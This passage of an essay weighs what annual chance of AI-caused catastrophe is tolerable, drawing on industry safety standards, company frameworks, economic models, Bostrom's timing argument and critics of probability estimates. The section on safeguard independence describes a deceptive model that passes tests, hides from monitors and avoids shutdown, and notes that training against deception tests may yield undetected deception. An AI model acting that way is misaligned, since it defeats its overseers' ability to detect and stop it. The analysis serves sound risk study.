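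He also guesses that an international ban on superintelligence would make the risk ten to a hundred times smaller, and that a huge investment in research on controlling AI would make it ten times smaller again. At best, the two together would cut the risk from 5% to 1 in 20,000. That is well under 1 in 4,000, but still about 17 times the limit of three in a million that Compton reportedly set for the atomic bomb.

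*Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* reaches a similar conclusion by listing the standards of many industries. The closest to AI is an international standard for electronic safety systems. For equipment in constant use, its strictest class requires a chance of dangerous failure below 1 in 100 million per hour, or about 1 in 11,400 per year. A 1-in-4,000 chance is nearly three times that, and a single failure of such a system would usually kill far fewer people than human extinction would.

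The list also includes Citicorp Center, a New York skyscraper. In 1978 its structural engineer found that it had about a 1-in-16 chance each year of collapsing in a storm, and welders reinforced it at night over the following weeks. Hubinger's yearly figure is about a sixth of the building's.

The list of numerical limits ends with a warning against relying on them. Its compiler fears that if regulators demand tiny probabilities of catastrophe, AI companies will produce fake estimates and clever experiments to support them. The compiler would rather have companies make the risk as low as reasonably practicable, and thinks abundant caution matters more than a perfectly accurate estimate.

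Häggström compares OpenAI's decision about whether to release GPT-5, which was still in the future when he wrote in August 2025, to a taxi driver's offer to jump the gap in a rising drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing you and your family, and no sensible person would agree to it. He sees three differences between the cases: nobody knows the probability for AI, far more is at stake, and the driver at least asks the passengers. In his view, all three call for more restraint from OpenAI than from the driver.

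The analogy is weakest in assuming that only five minutes are at stake. If the taxi were an ambulance and the passenger would otherwise die, a 1% risk might be well worth taking, and people who favour fast AI development think humanity is closer to the ambulance passenger's position.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest risk of extinction that a person would accept for the sake of AI. He puts his own at 2%, partly because AI might save us from other dangers. An annual risk of 1 in 4,000 would add up to about the same figure in eighty years. Häggström doesn't give his own figure, but says it is far below the risk he thinks we now face. He also warns against applying such a figure to each new model. If every release had a 2% chance of ending the world, the chance of survival would fall below 50% after 35 releases. At 1 in 4,000 per release,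 the total risk after 35 releases would be about 0.9%.

GPT-5 came out that same month without causing a catastrophe, but this is very weak evidence that the risk was low. Even at a 2% risk, we would expect 49 out of 50 such releases to go well.

### Why companies set limits on capabilities

No leading AI company appears to have published a limit on the probability of catastrophe it will accept. Koessler and colleagues found no clear limits of this kind in 2024, and in December 2025 the engineer writing for MIRI knew of no major developer that had published even an estimate of the risk left after its safety measures. Some companies publish other numbers. In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI said it wanted its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the dangerous requests in its tests, but that is a limit on behaviour in a test, not on the probability of catastrophe.

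AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead of risk thresholds. The first version of OpenAI's safety framework, from 2023, covered hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the ability to act independently. OpenAI would test a model in each area, rate it low, medium, high or critical, and use the highest rating to decide what the company could do with the model.

A company can test whether a model explains how to grow a dangerous virus, but it is harder to estimate the chance that somebody will use the model to start a pandemic, because that depends on people and events outside the company. Governments sometimes use an even simpler measure, the amount of computation used to train the model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Koessler and colleagues think computation is only good enough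 for identifying models that need a closer look.

Companies still need a reason for setting a capability threshold at a particular level. Koessler and colleagues recommend that they first decide how much risk they would accept, then work out which capabilities would exceed it. Suppose, for example, that a company will accept a 1-in-4,000 yearly chance that its model helps someone cause a pandemic, and that ten groups a year would try. Without safeguards, the model must not raise each group's chance of success by more than 1 in 40,000. If the company estimates from tests that the model raises it by 1 in 10,000, the total risk is 1 in 1,000 a year, so the company needs safeguards that would stop at least three-quarters of the groups.

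The number of groups that would try, ten, is a guess, and the answer changes in proportion to it. For this reason, Koessler and colleagues want companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now. They also worry that a risk threshold gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. But the best argument for a risk threshold seems to be that a limit set in advance makes it harder for a company to decide that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimate claim to set the limit.

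At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to define the point at which severe risks would be intolerable. The agreement let them define it by capabilities, safeguards or estimated risk, so a company could keep its promise without giving a probability.

Developers also tend to consider marginal risk, which is how much a particular model adds to the existing danger. This is reasonable up to a point. A model that repeats a poison recipe found in every library adds little risk, and if rivals offer equally capable models, one company's decision to hold back may protect nobody. But ten releases that each add 1 in 40,000 to the yearly risk together add 1 in 4,000. If each company measures its new model against its rivals' latest, the total risk can keep rising even though each increase looks negligible.

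### Could engineers calculate the risk?

Some researchers are trying to apply probabilistic risk assessment, which nuclear engineers use for reactors, to AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Wisakanto and colleagues that adapts methods from nuclear power and aviation, including ways of tracing how a feature of an AI system could lead to harm.

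The first difficulty is identifying all the risks, because an advanced AI system, unlike a reactor, can acquire new uses after its release. According to Ziosi and colleagues, most existing standards for managing AI risk were written for systems with one narrow job, and most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse a general-purpose model. Häggström adds that testers can't try every situation a model will encounter, and that users often discover new abilities months after a release.

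Assuming that safeguards fail independently is probably a bigger problem. Suppose a company tests a model before release, monitors it afterwards and can shut it down, and that each safeguard fails to stop a dangerous model one time in 100. If the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a million. But deception could defeat all three, just as a flood can disable all of a reactor's backup generators. If one dangerous model in 100 is deceptive enough to pass the tests, hide from the monitors and avoid being shut down, all three safeguards fail together about one time in 100.

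Attempts to fix a problem can also hide it. Engineers distinguish evident failures, such as a flat tyre on a moving car, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare in the boot. The MIRI essay warns that if developers train a model to pass tests for deception, they may teach it to deceive without getting caught, and so turn an evident failure into a hidden one. The test results would improve, but the danger would stay the same or grow.

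### When is economic growth worth the risk?

Most of these comparisons leave out benefits. The economist Charles Jones includes them in *The AI Dilemma* (2024), which examines how long a society should use an AI that makes people richer but might kill everyone. In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of causing extinction. Society can stop using it at any time and keep the consumption level it has reached.

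He assumes that a year of life is now worth about six times what a person consumes in a year. Another year of AI therefore gains 10% of a year's consumption, against an expected loss of 1% of six years' consumption, or 6% of a year's, so it is worth continuing. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, because the gain then equals the expected loss.

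How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a utility function. The table gives Jones's case and the result of putting the test value into the same equations:

| Benefit of each doubling of consumption | At a 1% yearly risk | At a 1-in-4,000 yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| The same as the previous doubling | Stop after 40 years; total risk 33% | Stop after about 3,900 years; total risk 63% |
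| Half the previous doubling | Stop after 4.5 years; total risk 4% | Stop after 40 years; total risk 1% |
| A quarter of the previous doubling | Stop after 2.4 years; total risk 2% | Stop after 21 years; total risk 0.5% |

The first row is hard to take seriously as advice. In Jones's case, following it would mean accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to become about 55 times as rich. In the other rows, wellbeing has an upper limit however rich people become, and they stop accepting risk much sooner. But even these more cautious people would accept a yearly 1-in-4,000 chance for decades if it really brought 10% growth, mainly because that is several times the growth rich countries usually achieve.

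Jones also considers AI that cures diseases. In that case people accept much larger risks, because they are weighing a chance of death against longer life, and extra years don't lose value as quickly as extra possessions.

The same approach implies that people should spend heavily to make AI safer. If people value small reductions in their risk of death at $10 million per life saved, close to what American agencies assume, removing a 1-in-4,000 risk is worth $2,500 a year to each person, or about $850 billion a year for the United States. In a 2025 paper, Jones concluded that spending at least 1% of national income each year on reducing AI risk would often be justified, even without counting future generations.

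### An operation on everyone

The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence ended ageing, so that everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. Counting only years of life, they would gain from building it if the chance of it killing them was below about 97%.

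That number makes almost any risk look acceptable, but it is the wrong one to use if we can also operate later. Bostrom's fuller models include that option, and under many of the assumptions he tries, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully.

Whether it is worth delaying superintelligence depends partly on the size of the risk. About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people, or 0.7%, die each year. If superintelligence would prevent all those deaths, a year's delay would be worthwhile for people now alive only if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by at least about 0.7 percentage points. If the risk is 10%, a year of safety research would have to bring it below about 9.3%. That seems possible, though nobody knows whether the research would achieve it.

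By this calculation, a one-off risk of 1 in 4,000 could never justify waiting a year. The expected deaths are about 2 million, as many as die worldwide every twelve or thirteen days, so even removing the risk completely would justify only that much delay. This is the strongest case for accepting a 1-in-4,000 chance of catastrophe, but it assumes that the technology would certainly end death from every cause. If there is only a one-in-ten chance of that, removing the risk would justify a delay of about four months.

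The calculation also gives no weight to people who haven't been born. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom argued that if we count all possible future lives, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. The two papers are compatible because they start from different moral views. But anyone who gives future generations even a little weight will want to wait much longer than the first calculation suggests. Häggström thinks the long-term argument is unnecessary because the danger to people now alive is reason enough to act.

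Bostrom's patient also differs from an ordinary one in being 8.2 billion people, who haven't agreed to the operation and don't all have the same illness. An 85-year-old may have no chance of living longer unless the technology arrives soon. A ten-year-old can probably wait thirty years and still benefit, and has much more to lose if it goes wrong, so a bet that is good on average may be bad for most children.

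Requiring everyone's consent would not work either. Häggström points out that no large project could go ahead if each person had a veto, and that it is wrong to call it informed consent if people can't opt out. He proposes democratic consent instead, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters know enough to judge it. This would still leave out children and, unless many countries took part, most of the world, but it would be better than the present arrangement, in which a few companies decide. The philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times (*If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030*, 2026) that the people who bear most of the risk are not the ones making the decisions. She compared the decision-makers to bankers in the 2008 financial crisis, because the decision-makers are gambling with other people's lives more than their own.

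### Do these probabilities mean anything?

These calculations all start from a probability of catastrophe, and many critics think nobody has a sound way to estimate one. Narayanan and Kapoor republished their 2024 essay in 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, because they thought the new estimates were no more rigorous than the old ones. An insurer can predict car crashes from the records of similar drivers, whereas AI forecasters have looked to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. Asteroid risk can be calculated from theory, but there is no equivalent theory for AI. That leaves forecasters' opinions, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that expressing them as percentages gives them more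 credibility than they deserve.

Critics who call these figures opinions are right, but the same objection applies to any confident claim that the risk is small. Anyone who puts the risk below 1 in 4,000 a year also needs a set of similar cases or a theory, and has neither. Véliz thinks the wide spread of forecasts shows that "we are clueless", but she also thinks the superforecasters' low estimates are probably closer to the truth.

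*We're all going to die?*, an essay by a political scientist, suggests treating the percentages as statements of personal confidence, unlike the odds in a lottery, and argues that a danger this large is worth discussing even when the odds are minuscule. That seems the sensible way to use them. An estimate that could be wrong by a factor of a hundred can't settle whether a company has met a limit of 1 in 10,000, but it can show that the company hasn't yet given good reason to believe it has.

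Another complaint is that talk of extinction distorts the discussion. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence*, almost any sacrifice seems justified when weighed against extinction, but we can infer little about how likely an outcome is from how severe it would be. Its example of good practice is the Manhattan Project, whose scientists took seriously the fear that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere and worked through the physics before testing it.

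The severity of a catastrophe matters a great deal in deciding how much probability to accept, as the standards for aircraft and dams show, even though it is little guide to how probable the catastrophe is. The Manhattan Project is an awkward example for anyone who wants the worriers to prove their case, because the people who wanted to explode the bomb did the calculations themselves beforehand. Applying the same practice to AI would require the companies to show that their systems are safe, which is what Häggström and the former refinery engineer ask for.

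Breakthrough Journal, a magazine that generally favours new technology, argues that extinction is the wrong test. It discusses a 2025 study by RAND, an American research organisation, which found that a nuclear war started by AI could not kill everyone because there aren't enough warheads. Such a war might still kill hundreds of millions or even billions of people, but a policy that considers only extinction would ignore it. The magazine calls on analysts to trace how particular disasters could happen, and expects most of them to involve people misusing AI in ways that existing safeguards could address.

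This is good advice, and following it tends to raise the relevant probability. A disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity must be at least as likely as one that kills everyone, because the first category includes the second. Scaled in proportion to 820 million deaths, the British limit is 1 in 82 billion a year. Even the risk that experts forecast for slow AI progress is more than 20 million times that limit.

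Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that a scientific claim must be one that evidence could disprove (Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*). Nobody could check a forecast of extinction after it came true, but people can check many of the steps that would lead there. Eric Xing, a computer scientist who also has a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News that making a virus involves exact sequences, temperatures and timing, so a design from a chatbot would probably fail. Laboratories can use harmless organisms to test how much AI helps with such work.

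Forecasters can also predict smaller disasters. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project in which AI systems estimate the chance that AI will cause disasters that kill anywhere from a thousand people to a tenth of the world's population. They put the chance of a disaster at the top of that range at less than 0.5% by 2030. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Forecasters who turn out to be badly wrong about events of that size will find it hard to defend their extinction estimates, though they could be right about smaller disasters and still be wrong about extinction.
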